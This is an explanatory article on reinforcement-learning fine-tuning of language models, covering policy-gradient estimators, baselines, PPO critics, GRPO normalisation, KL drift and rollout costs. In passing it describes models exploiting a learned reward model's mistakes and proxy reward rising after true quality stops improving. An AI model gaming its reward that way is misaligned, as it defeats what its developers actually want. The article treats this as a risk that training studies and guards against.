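# Policy-gradient training for reward-driven fine-tuning: sample costs, stability and drift under learned rewards

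## Fine-tuning a language model with rewards

Reward-driven fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and then usually learns the question-and-answer format by imitating written examples. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning. The model responds to prompts, a scoring system rates the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, as does much of the mathematical and programming skill of models that reason at length before they answer. Most of the algorithms in use are policy-gradient methods.

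### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model already fits that definition. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible first token; given the prompt and the first token, it assigns one to every possible second token, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of these steps, where π stands for the policy:

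π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. A long response is improbable even when each token is very likely. For example, a thousand tokens at 99% each have a combined probability of about 4 in 100,000. Training software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

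In each training iteration, the system takes a batch of prompts and samples one or more complete responses to each, called rollouts, from the model. It scores the rollouts, uses them to compute a small change to the model's parameters that should raise the expected reward (the policy gradient), and applies the change. A run repeats this thousands of times or more, each time with new responses from the updated model. Wolfe, in an overview of reinforcement learning for language models, summarizes the process as two alternating steps, rollouts and policy updates.

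Fine-tuning a language model with rewards is an unusual use of reinforcement learning, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a classic exercise, a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, starting from random behaviour and collecting a reward for every moment the pole stays up. A language model starts with considerable ability, which careless training can damage. It also typically receives a single score for an entire response, which doesn't show which tokens earned it. The same usually holds for agents, which are models that call tools and run programs over many steps. For an agent, a rollout is the whole episode, and the score tends to arrive at the end.

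The loop also differs from imitation, which raises the probability of supplied texts even if the model would never have produced them. In the loop, each update directly reinforces only responses that the model has just produced, but it also affects other responses because they all depend on the same parameters. Lambert reports that gains on the training questions carry over to new questions and to some domains not covered in training.

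### Where the reward comes from

For many requests, no program can tell a good response from a bad one. Judging whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and complete, for example, takes something like taste. In such cases, developers train a second network, called a reward model, on human or AI judgements to score responses. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

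The best-known recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected member. To get from pairs to scores, the recipe uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

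P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, and a score difference of 1 gives 73% for the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the network to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that responses written by their contractors had an average score of zero.

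The other source of reward is a verifier, a program that checks the response. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests.

Either way, the score that training optimises (the proxy reward) stands in for the quality that developers want (the true reward), and the two can differ. The gap is easy to see with reward models such as InstructGPT's. The contractors who compared outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of contractors they had not learned from about 70% of the time. This is close to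 the limit set by human disagreement, but the models still got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong. The team also knowingly accepted a second gap by having contractors prioritise helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness, which the team cared about most, in the final evaluations.

Verifiers leave less room for such errors. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used no neural reward model for an early version, R1-Zero. In a passage Wolfe quotes, the company explains that a model under large-scale training may learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and that retraining the reward model takes resources and complicates the work. Wolfe considers the risk of exploitation much lower with deterministic checks, which seems right for a question like the one about primes. But a check of the final answer still accepts a response that reached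 77 by faulty reasoning, and a set of tests covers only the inputs its writers included. Verifiers also haven't replaced learned rewards. According to Lambert, the last stage of the full DeepSeek-R1 recipe combined verifiers for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

### Whose samples, and what the method learns

The available algorithms differ in where their samples come from and in what they learn. On-policy learning uses samples from the current model, while off-policy learning uses samples from another model or an older version of the same one. A policy-based method directly adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise the expected reward. A value-based method learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, then chooses one with a high prediction.

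The two distinctions are independent in principle but tend to go together in practice. The deep Q-network, a value-based method, stores its past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it. Policy-gradient methods use recent samples and then discard them. Wolfe describes REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, as strictly on-policy. Its successors tolerate slightly outdated samples, and Lambert describes the whole family as on-policy in its derivation but slightly off-policy in most applications. Some policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come from a partial response. These methods are still not value-based, because the critic only helps compute the update and the policy produces every token.

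### Measuring how far the model has moved

The starting policy is the model as it stands when reward-driven training begins. The usual measure of how far training has moved the model from there is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all responses y, of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting policy gives each of them half the time. If training shifts the model to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the probabilities didn't change, and about 0.69 nats if the model always gave the same answer.

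The order of the two policies affects the result, and exchanging P and Q gives 0.51 nats for the same shift. The usual convention puts the trained policy first, so the average runs over the responses the trained model now gives. Lambert notes that this direction yields a large value when the new model puts substantial probability on something the old one made very unlikely. This direction is also convenient because the rollouts are already samples from the trained policy. Averaging ln P(y) − ln Q(y) over them gives an estimate without listing all possible responses, which would be impossible.

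Over a long response, the divergences of individual tokens add up. Ten independent choices, each shifted from 50/50 to 90/10, give a total of 3.7 nats. For the same model, the divergence per response can therefore be hundreds or thousands of times the divergence per token, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

Many training runs penalise this quantity by maximising the expected reward minus β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy), where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the starting policy, though Lambert mentions that it can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has stopped. Many runs that use verifiers drop the penalty. A model's drift, its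 distance from the starting policy, can be measured whether or not training restrains it.

### A short history

Lambert traces the basic method to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps on each batch of samples where the standard method takes one. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2020, researchers had combined reinforcement learning with a reward model to train language models to summarise and to continue texts in a given style. In 2022, InstructGPT extended that method to a broad range of written instructions, using PPO. Contractors preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced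 GRPO, which removes PPO's critic and instead compares each response with a group of others to the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale training with verifiers popular in 2025, although its reinforcement learning took only 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. The main change since then has been in the training systems. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a growing move away from strict alternation between generating responses and updating the model. In the fully asynchronous systems that *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) examines, some machines keep producing rollouts while others train, so the samples are somewhat stale by the time training uses them.

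### The question

A learned reward can become less accurate in this loop, because every update changes the responses it has to score and may make them unlike those it learned to judge. The reward model for InstructGPT, for example, learned mostly from responses by models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. If the reward model overrates some new habit, the next update makes the habit more common, the next batch contains more of it, and the error compounds. But learning from the model's own output might also restrain training, since an update can directly reinforce only what the model already does at least some of the time. A method that learned from a large store of other models' responses would not have quite the same feedback or restraint. How does an optimiser that learns from its own fresh samples affect the reliability of a learned reward?

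## How a policy gradient is computed and why it is noisy

For a language model, nobody can compute exactly which parameter change would raise the expected reward fastest, because the expected reward is an average over every response the model could give. Policy-gradient methods estimate that change from a few sampled responses. These estimates are right on average, but any single estimate can be very inaccurate, and the main algorithms differ largely in how they reduce this error.

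### From expected reward to an update

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y and R(y) its reward. The expected reward is

J = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) × R(y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J rises as each parameter rises. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the reward of any given response, so

∇J = the sum, over all y, of R(y) × ∇π(y)

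This sum has a term for every possible response, and its terms carry no probability weights, so sampling from the model wouldn't estimate it. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ ln π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇ ln π(y). Substituting gives

∇J = the sum, over all y, of π(y) × R(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

The policy gradient is the average of R(y) × ∇ ln π(y) over responses sampled from the model. REINFORCE estimates it by sampling a response, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the response's log probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, only if the samples come from the current model, so the method needs fresh samples as the model changes. Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that such updates look much like ordinary supervised learning, except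 that the model being trained wrote the examples.

The software differentiates the log probability, which varies smoothly with the parameters, and treats the reward as a constant. The reward can therefore come from a program that runs tests or from a person's verdict, neither of which has a usable gradient. However, the update then reflects only how well a response scored, not how it should change to score better.

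Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has a reward of 1 while the others have a reward of 0. The model computes these probabilities from three adjustable numbers, called logits, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A response's log probability rises with its own logit at a rate of 1 minus its probability, and falls with any other response's logit at a rate equal to that other response's probability. For the second response, ∇ ln π is therefore (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1). The other two responses add nothing to the sum because their reward is 0, so the exact gradient is 0.2 × (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), or (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02). Adding this gradient to the logits, with a step size of one, raises the probability of the second response from 0.20 to about 0.25.

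We can estimate the same gradient from one sample. Four times in five, the sampled response has zero reward and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), which is five times the exact gradient. The variance, meaning the average squared distance between the estimate and the exact gradient, is about 0.182. Its square root is about 0.43, twice the length of the exact gradient. Averaging over n samples divides the variance by n.

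Longer responses make the gradient estimate noisier. The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a single reward multiplies the gradient of every term. If a thousand-token solution reaches the right answer despite a detour, the update reinforces the detour too. These errors cancel only over many responses.

Averaging over more samples does not remove errors in the reward, because it only brings the estimate closer to the gradient of the wrong reward. If a reward model wrongly gives the third response 1.5, the exact gradient becomes (−0.245, 0.13, 0.115). The third response now has the highest reward, but its logit does not increase the most because the model seldom produces it. As training makes it more common, the expected reward passes 1, and every later update lowers the logit of the second response, the only good one.

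### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward. The result, R(y) − b, is the advantage when b is the expected reward. Subtraction leaves the average update unchanged because the average of b × ∇ ln π(y) is zero:

the sum of π(y) × b × ∇π(y) / π(y) = b × ∇(the sum of π(y)) = b × ∇1 = 0

Probabilities add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The proof requires only that b not depend on the sampled response, so b can depend on the prompt or, when the update treats each token separately, on the tokens that came before.

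In the example, the expected reward is 0.2. Using it as the baseline cuts the single-sample variance from about 0.182 to 0.110. A failed sample now affects the update, since its advantage of −0.2 makes that response slightly less likely, and a success has a weight of 0.8 instead of 1. A baseline of about 0.5 would reduce the variance further, to 0.069, but the expected reward is easier to estimate and is the usual target.

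Baselines matter more with a reward model because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten points to all three rewards would not change the exact gradient, but without a baseline the variance would rise from 0.182 to about 51. Each update would strongly increase the probability of whichever response was sampled, and the useful signal would be the small differences between these large increases.

### Three ways to estimate the expected reward

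PPO relies on a critic, whose predictions of the reward still to come allow a different advantage for each token, through a formula known as generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let V(t) be the critic's prediction just before token t, and r(t) the reward at that token, which is usually zero until the last one. Leaving aside a discount factor that language-model training often sets to 1, the formula starts from the surprise at each token,

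δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

and defines the advantage as δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …, with λ between 0 and 1. After the last token, V is zero. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(t). At λ = 0 only the immediate change in the prediction counts.

Suppose the second and third responses in the example begin with the same token and the first begins with a different one. An exact critic predicts 0.2 at the start and 0.67 after the shared token, because two thirds of the responses that begin with that token succeed. The model then samples the third response, which fails. At λ = 1 its first token has an advantage of −0.2, even though that token made success more likely. At λ = 0 the first token has an advantage of +0.47 and the second −0.67, which correctly attributes the failure to the second token.

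That precision depends on the critic. If the critic wrongly rated the shared token below the first token of the other response, training at λ = 0 would push the model towards failure however many samples it averaged. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed critic and fresh samples, the critic's errors leave the average update correct at λ = 1 because they only shift the baseline, while at any lower value errors about later tokens bias the update. Lowering λ therefore reduces noise but adds bias. A critic trained under a learned reward predicts the reward model's scores, including its mistakes.

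The other two methods need no critic. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and sets each one's baseline to the average reward of the others. Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, so the estimate stays unbiased. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage.

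Including a response's own reward in the average is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for a group of G responses, the reward minus the group mean is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, so a slightly larger step size makes up the difference. The table gives the advantages in the running example when one of five samples succeeds.

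| Method | Success | Failure | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic, λ = 1 (first token) | 0.8 | −0.2 | Unbiased |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.25 | Unbiased |
| Group mean only | 0.8 | −0.2 | Unbiased direction, 4/5 the size |
| GRPO (group mean, then division) | 2 | −0.5 | Weights prompts differently |

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division changes only the step size for a single prompt, but across many prompts it changes what training optimises. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups the division multiplies that prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time, 2.5 at 20% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE raises the average of p over the prompts, while idealised GRPO raises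 the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is that factor. Fine-tuning only on the correct samples raises the average of ln p, which gives a prompt at 1% a factor of 100.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this effect a question-level difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. It also drops a division by response length. Dividing by length made each token of a long wrong answer count for less than each token of a short one, which may have encouraged long answers. Several open-source versions of PPO had the same length bias before GRPO appeared.

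How much weight the division shifts depends on the mix of prompts. For Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. Other things being equal, the update from a group of eight with one success is 66% as strong as the update from an evenly split group with the division, and 44% as strong without it. Groups with one success are also noisy. As *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out, they provide only one response to learn success from, so any accident in that response goes uncorrected.

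The reweighting is called a "bias", but it is not clearly harmful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain p. They also note that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them, which is to answer every question correctly every time. They compare the dispute to the one over which standard loss function is best for classification, where the answer depends on the task.

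Their argument assumes that each response is simply right or wrong. When the outcome depends partly on chance, the division can change which answer is best. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the outcome that occurred. Under that reward, the best policy is to state the true probability. In the first experiment, a minimal model chose among 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for 20 categories of question with known rates. After training with GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for categories with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for those below.

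The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and real laboratory data. The model predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 under GRPO, compared with 0.04 or less under PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division. Accuracy at a 50% threshold was about the same for all four, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

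A group of two responses shows the cause. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the two sampled responses predict 70% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so on average it scores about 0.15 lower. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of these differences, leaving +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse. The 90% prediction now gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, for an average advantage of +0.4. Bereket and Leskovec show that the distortion grows as the model becomes more confident, because confident predictions differ little in reward when they are right and a lot when they are wrong, so the division shrinks the penalty for being wrong the most.

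Their result doesn't carry over directly to a reward model, which always gives the same response the same score. But the formula still divides by the standard deviation, so eight responses whose scores span a hundredth of a point get advantages as large as eight whose scores span a whole point. If differences that small are mostly the reward model's noise, GRPO trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

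### Why language-model training dropped the critic

A critic adds substantial memory and computation because it is typically a second network about as large as the policy. PPO may need four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy. The critic is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score, because it must learn the value of each earlier token without a reward there. *DeepSeekMath* gives both reasons for replacing the critic with the average reward of a group of responses, 64 per question in its case. DeepSeek then used this method, GRPO, in its flagship model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

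*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that well-trained language models don't have the noise problem the critic was meant to solve. Such a model puts nearly all its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates should be much less erratic. Earlier researchers who found REINFORCE too noisy for text had started from random or weak models. The team tested the argument by varying λ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Lowering λ reduces noise but adds bias, and in this setting it reduced the reward. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, and fell steadily as λ went down to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

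They also compared complete methods, using GPT-4 to judge outputs against reference texts. RLOO with four samples per prompt beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset, RLOO's and PPO's win rates were 43.7% and 29.2% with one base model and 64.1% and 32.0% with another. The last gap probably overstates the difference between the methods. PPO's responses in that run averaged 16 tokens and RLOO's 61, which looks more like a failed PPO run than a fair test of critics. The λ experiment is better evidence because it changes only one variable. But its texts were limited to 512 tokens, and a critic can help little when a short reply gets a single score at the end.

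### Why a critic returned in 2026

GRPO is harder to use for training agents. An episode can run to hundreds of tool calls, and some episodes take far longer than others. GRPO can't compute a group's advantages until its slowest episode finishes, and in an asynchronous system the policy keeps changing while the finished episodes wait. Some environments also allow only one attempt per task, so there is no group to average over. Using a group average also gives every step of a long episode the same advantage, whether or not the step helped.

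Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore went back to a critic. Their method, SAO, samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it arrives. With no group to average over, the advantage is only as good as the critic, and most of the method's design goes into making the critic accurate:

- The critic gets two updates for every update of the policy, so that its predictions keep up with the changing model.
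- Its attention layers, which carry information between tokens, stay frozen. The team had traced unstable critic training mainly to them.
- The critic trains on a large body of data before reinforcement learning begins.
- GAE skips the text that tools return. It links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next, since the model didn't write what lies between.

SAO also uses a form of clipping that discards any token whose probability has shifted too far since the model generated it. This rule doesn't involve the critic, so the informative comparison is with a version of GRPO that uses the same rule. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with both methods. On mathematics problems with access to Python, SAO scored 97.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, against 93.5% for GRPO with the clipping rule, and 74.8% against 70.8% on the harder BeyondAIME.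 On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, it scored 29.8% against 27.0%. The two methods were level at first and separated after about 400 steps. Standard GRPO, without the clipping rule, collapsed at around step 160.

The method's performance depends heavily on the critic's quality. With one critic update per step instead of two, the BeyondAIME score fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. With the attention layers unfrozen, the AIME score fell from 97.3% to 90.6%. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt meant that training barely changed the model's scores, which went from 80.4% to 79.8% on AIME and from 53.3% to 55.3% on BeyondAIME. A running average also adapts slowly when the reward changes. In a simulated writing task whose preferred style changed twice, the version with a critic recovered quickly after each change, while the version with a running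 average took longer and settled at a lower reward.

The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters (40 billion active per token), used SAO in its agent training. This shows that the method can run at scale, but not that the critic was better than a group average at that size, because the published comparisons all use the 30-billion-parameter model. Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for smaller models, or for training on human preferences outside agent tasks.

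Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly because the pretrained critic isn't public. Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, reproduced the rest and started the critic as a copy of the policy. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 500 steps and tested them on three years of AIME problems. GRPO scored higher on plain-text reasoning, averaging 63.6% against 61.9% for training with the critic. When the model could call a Python interpreter, training with the critic scored higher, at 63.2% against 61.8%. Each margin is about one and a half of the 90 problems, so the pattern matters more than either number. That pattern is consistent with the original paper by Hou and colleagues, which compared SAO with GRPO on mathematics only when the model had access to Python.

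At step 100, the single-rollout method trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on plain reasoning and 6.0 on tool use. Bai and colleagues attribute this early deficit to the untrained critic. When policy updates began at step 10, the critic's predictions were much worse than guessing the average return, and they took until about step 30 or 36 to match it. With λ below 1, these errors fed directly into the advantages. This explanation fits the tool-use run, where the model lagged from the beginning. It fits the reasoning run less well, because the gap there opened only after about step 50, when the critic was already better than guessing the average. Their other explanation seems more plausible for that run: a single solution with one reward at the end has little internal structure for a critic to exploit, and a group of solutions already supplies a good baseline.

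Their own method, Li²SAO, starts by sampling responses in groups of eight. It trains the policy on the group advantages while the critic learns which responses in a group succeed. Once the critic is reliable enough, training switches permanently to single rollouts, which happened at around step 140 in the mathematics runs. The team also tried all three methods on software issues with two 30-billion-parameter models.

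| Task | GRPO | Critic without pretraining | Groups first, then critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, plain text | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| AIME, with Python | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, general model | 24.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding model | 52.8% | 53.2% | 54.2% |

The critic without pretraining solved four more of the 500 software issues than GRPO with the general model and two more with the coding model, differences too small to show which method is better. The combined method solved 13 more than GRPO with the general model and seven more with the coding model. Its largest gain over the critic alone came on plain-text reasoning, where the group average had been a better baseline than the critic.

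## What fresh samples cost and how much each one teaches

"Sample efficiency" can mean how much a model learns per token it generates, per prompt in the training set, or per human label. Policy-gradient methods do badly on the first measure and fairly well on the other two.

A fixed set of prompts can yield many training samples because the model can attempt each prompt repeatedly, and its answers change as it learns. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, trained models on 17,917 mathematics problems, using 256 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt at each step. Over 1,000 steps, that makes about two million rollouts, or 114 per problem. Labels can be reused even more. A verifier needs one reference answer per problem, and a reward model can score any number of responses once it has been trained on human comparisons. Training with a learned reward therefore relies on scores for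 many responses that no person has judged.

Generated tokens are the weak point. A rollout is expensive to produce and returns very little information, and the method soon discards it.

### Where the time goes

For each token a language model writes, the hardware must read the model's weights from memory. It processes existing text much faster because it can handle many tokens in parallel. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference while a 30-billion-parameter model worked on software issues. New tokens made up 3% of all the tokens the model processed but took 74% of the time. The rest were mostly instructions, tool output and earlier turns, which the model only had to read.

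Generation usually takes longer than training because policy updates work on finished text. In runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues found that generation took 81.8% of the combined time, even though 32 GPUs produced episodes and only eight trained the model. This share varies with the workload. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. In the paper's own runs, the share was 49% with fairly short responses and 58% with longer reasoning.

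Adding GPUs speeds up generation less than proportionally. Each group of GPUs that generates text holds its own copy of the weights and must read them at every step, however many responses it is writing. When Zhu and colleagues went from 16 generating GPUs to 24, 50% more, generation time fell by only 10.3%. They estimated that even with unlimited hardware and a separate copy of the model for every episode, generation would take 216 seconds per batch, compared with 164 for training, because the steps of an episode have to happen in order.

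Unequal response lengths waste more time. Suppose a batch has 63 responses of 2,000 tokens and one of 20,000. The average is under 2,300 tokens, but if the update must wait for the whole batch, the hardware that finished the short responses sits idle for about nine tenths of the generation time. With agents, completion times vary even more because some episodes also wait for slow tools. Many systems therefore let generation and training overlap, which means training on slightly stale samples.

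*PEARL*, a system by Zhu and colleagues, uses idle training GPUs to generate rollouts and adds spare GPUs from a shared cluster when they are available. Its throughput was 2.2 to 2.8 times that of a system with fixed resources, partly because it had more GPUs. Compared with a system that could use the same spare GPUs, its throughput was at most 27% higher for one model and 36% higher for another. Engineering of this kind speeds up rollout generation but doesn't change how much the model learns from each rollout.

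### How much a pass/fail reward can teach

Information theory measures a result by how surprising it was. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-hundred event 6.6. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the verdict on one rollout carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, known as the binary entropy. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and about 0.08 bits at 1%, where nearly every verdict is the failure one would have predicted. A teacher who simply revealed the correct answer to that second problem would convey 6.6 bits, some eighty times as much.

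Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), divided this ceiling by the length of a rollout. He estimates that ordinary text offers a model about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, while a reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens offers at most 1 bit in total, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For a million-token agent episode, the ceiling is a millionth of a bit per token. John Schulman similarly argues in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* that reinforcement learning absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised training when episodes are thousands of tokens long.

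Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. A model may learn much less in either kind of training, and plenty of the information in pretraining text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit above 1 bit per episode, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

A reward model routinely gives partial credit. Its score has many digits, so it can in principle carry many bits per response. Those bits describe the reward model's rating, which is informative about true quality only to the extent that the two agree.

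### When a whole group teaches nothing

Methods that compare responses within a group, such as GRPO and RLOO, can lose even the little that a verdict offers. If all N rollouts for a prompt pass or all of them fail, every reward equals the group average, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A group has a signal only if it contains at least one success and one failure, which happens with probability

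1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The table gives this probability for groups of eight, next to the information in a single verdict and in a revealed answer.

| Success rate | One verdict, on average | Revealed correct answer | Groups of eight with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 57% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits | 57% |
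| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 8% |

Enlarging the group helps only slowly when a prompt's success rate is near 0% or 100%. At a success rate of 1%, doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts raises the chance of a signal to only 15%. Li and colleagues calculate that such a prompt needs an average of 100 rollouts to produce both a success and a failure, and 229 for a 90% chance of producing both. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs an average of three.

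They also tracked wasted rollouts over a full GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During roughly the first 70 steps the model failed at most problems, and at the worst point about 95% of prompts had no successful rollout. The middle of the run was more productive. Towards the end, around 40% of prompts had only successes and 20% had only failures. The share of rollouts that contributed to the update never exceeded 60%, and by step 1,000 it had dropped to about 20%. The run took about 1,400 GPU hours, so hundreds of those hours went into generating text that had no effect on the model.

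A critic avoids advantages of exactly zero but can't add information. If it correctly predicts a 1% success rate, each failure has an advantage of −0.01 and barely changes the model. A reward model also rarely produces exact ties, but a tiny difference between scores may be only noise.

### Spending rollouts where they help

The simplest remedy is to filter prompts. The trainer discards groups with no signal, and may draw new prompts until the batch is full. Every prompt in the update then contributes something, but the compute used to generate the discarded groups is still lost. Dropping prompts before generation saves that compute but risks giving up on problems the model could still learn. At the end of a run with Li and colleagues' own method, the model's latest attempts had all failed on about 3,600 problems, 577 of which it had solved at least once during training.

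Their own proposal keeps every prompt and varies the number of rollouts. At each step it divides a fixed total, 2,048 in the main experiments, so as to maximise the sum over prompts of

[1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N] × p(1 − p)²

The bracketed term is the chance that the group provides a training signal. The other factor approximates how much an update would then raise the success rate, and it is highest when the model solves the problem a third of the time. The true success rate p is unknown, so the method uses the rate from the previous pass through the data. Problems the model always solves get a minimum of two rollouts, and any rollouts left over go to problems it has not solved. Some problems received as many as 93 rollouts.

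The share of useful rollouts rose by 20 to 40%. Average scores on mathematics and science tests rose by 1.9, 2.3 and 3.8 points over ordinary GRPO for three of the four models. For the fourth, an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, the paper reports a gain of 2.7 points, but the individual test scores it lists imply only about half a point. Li and colleagues estimate that ordinary GRPO would need about twice the computation to match their method. But they counted rollouts rather than tokens, so if hard problems lead to longer answers, shifting rollouts towards them takes more computation than that count suggests.

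Down-sampling addresses the memory limits of the update step. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) observed in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that generation becomes much more efficient in large batches, while updates soon run out of memory. With a 3-billion-parameter model, going from 8 to 512 rollouts per GPU made generation 21 times faster per token, but the update could process at most 32 at once. So they generate many rollouts and train on a few, choosing the subset whose rewards vary most. With pass/fail rewards, that subset is half successes and half failures, where there are enough of each. Keeping only the best responses worked much worse, since the model then had no failures to learn from.

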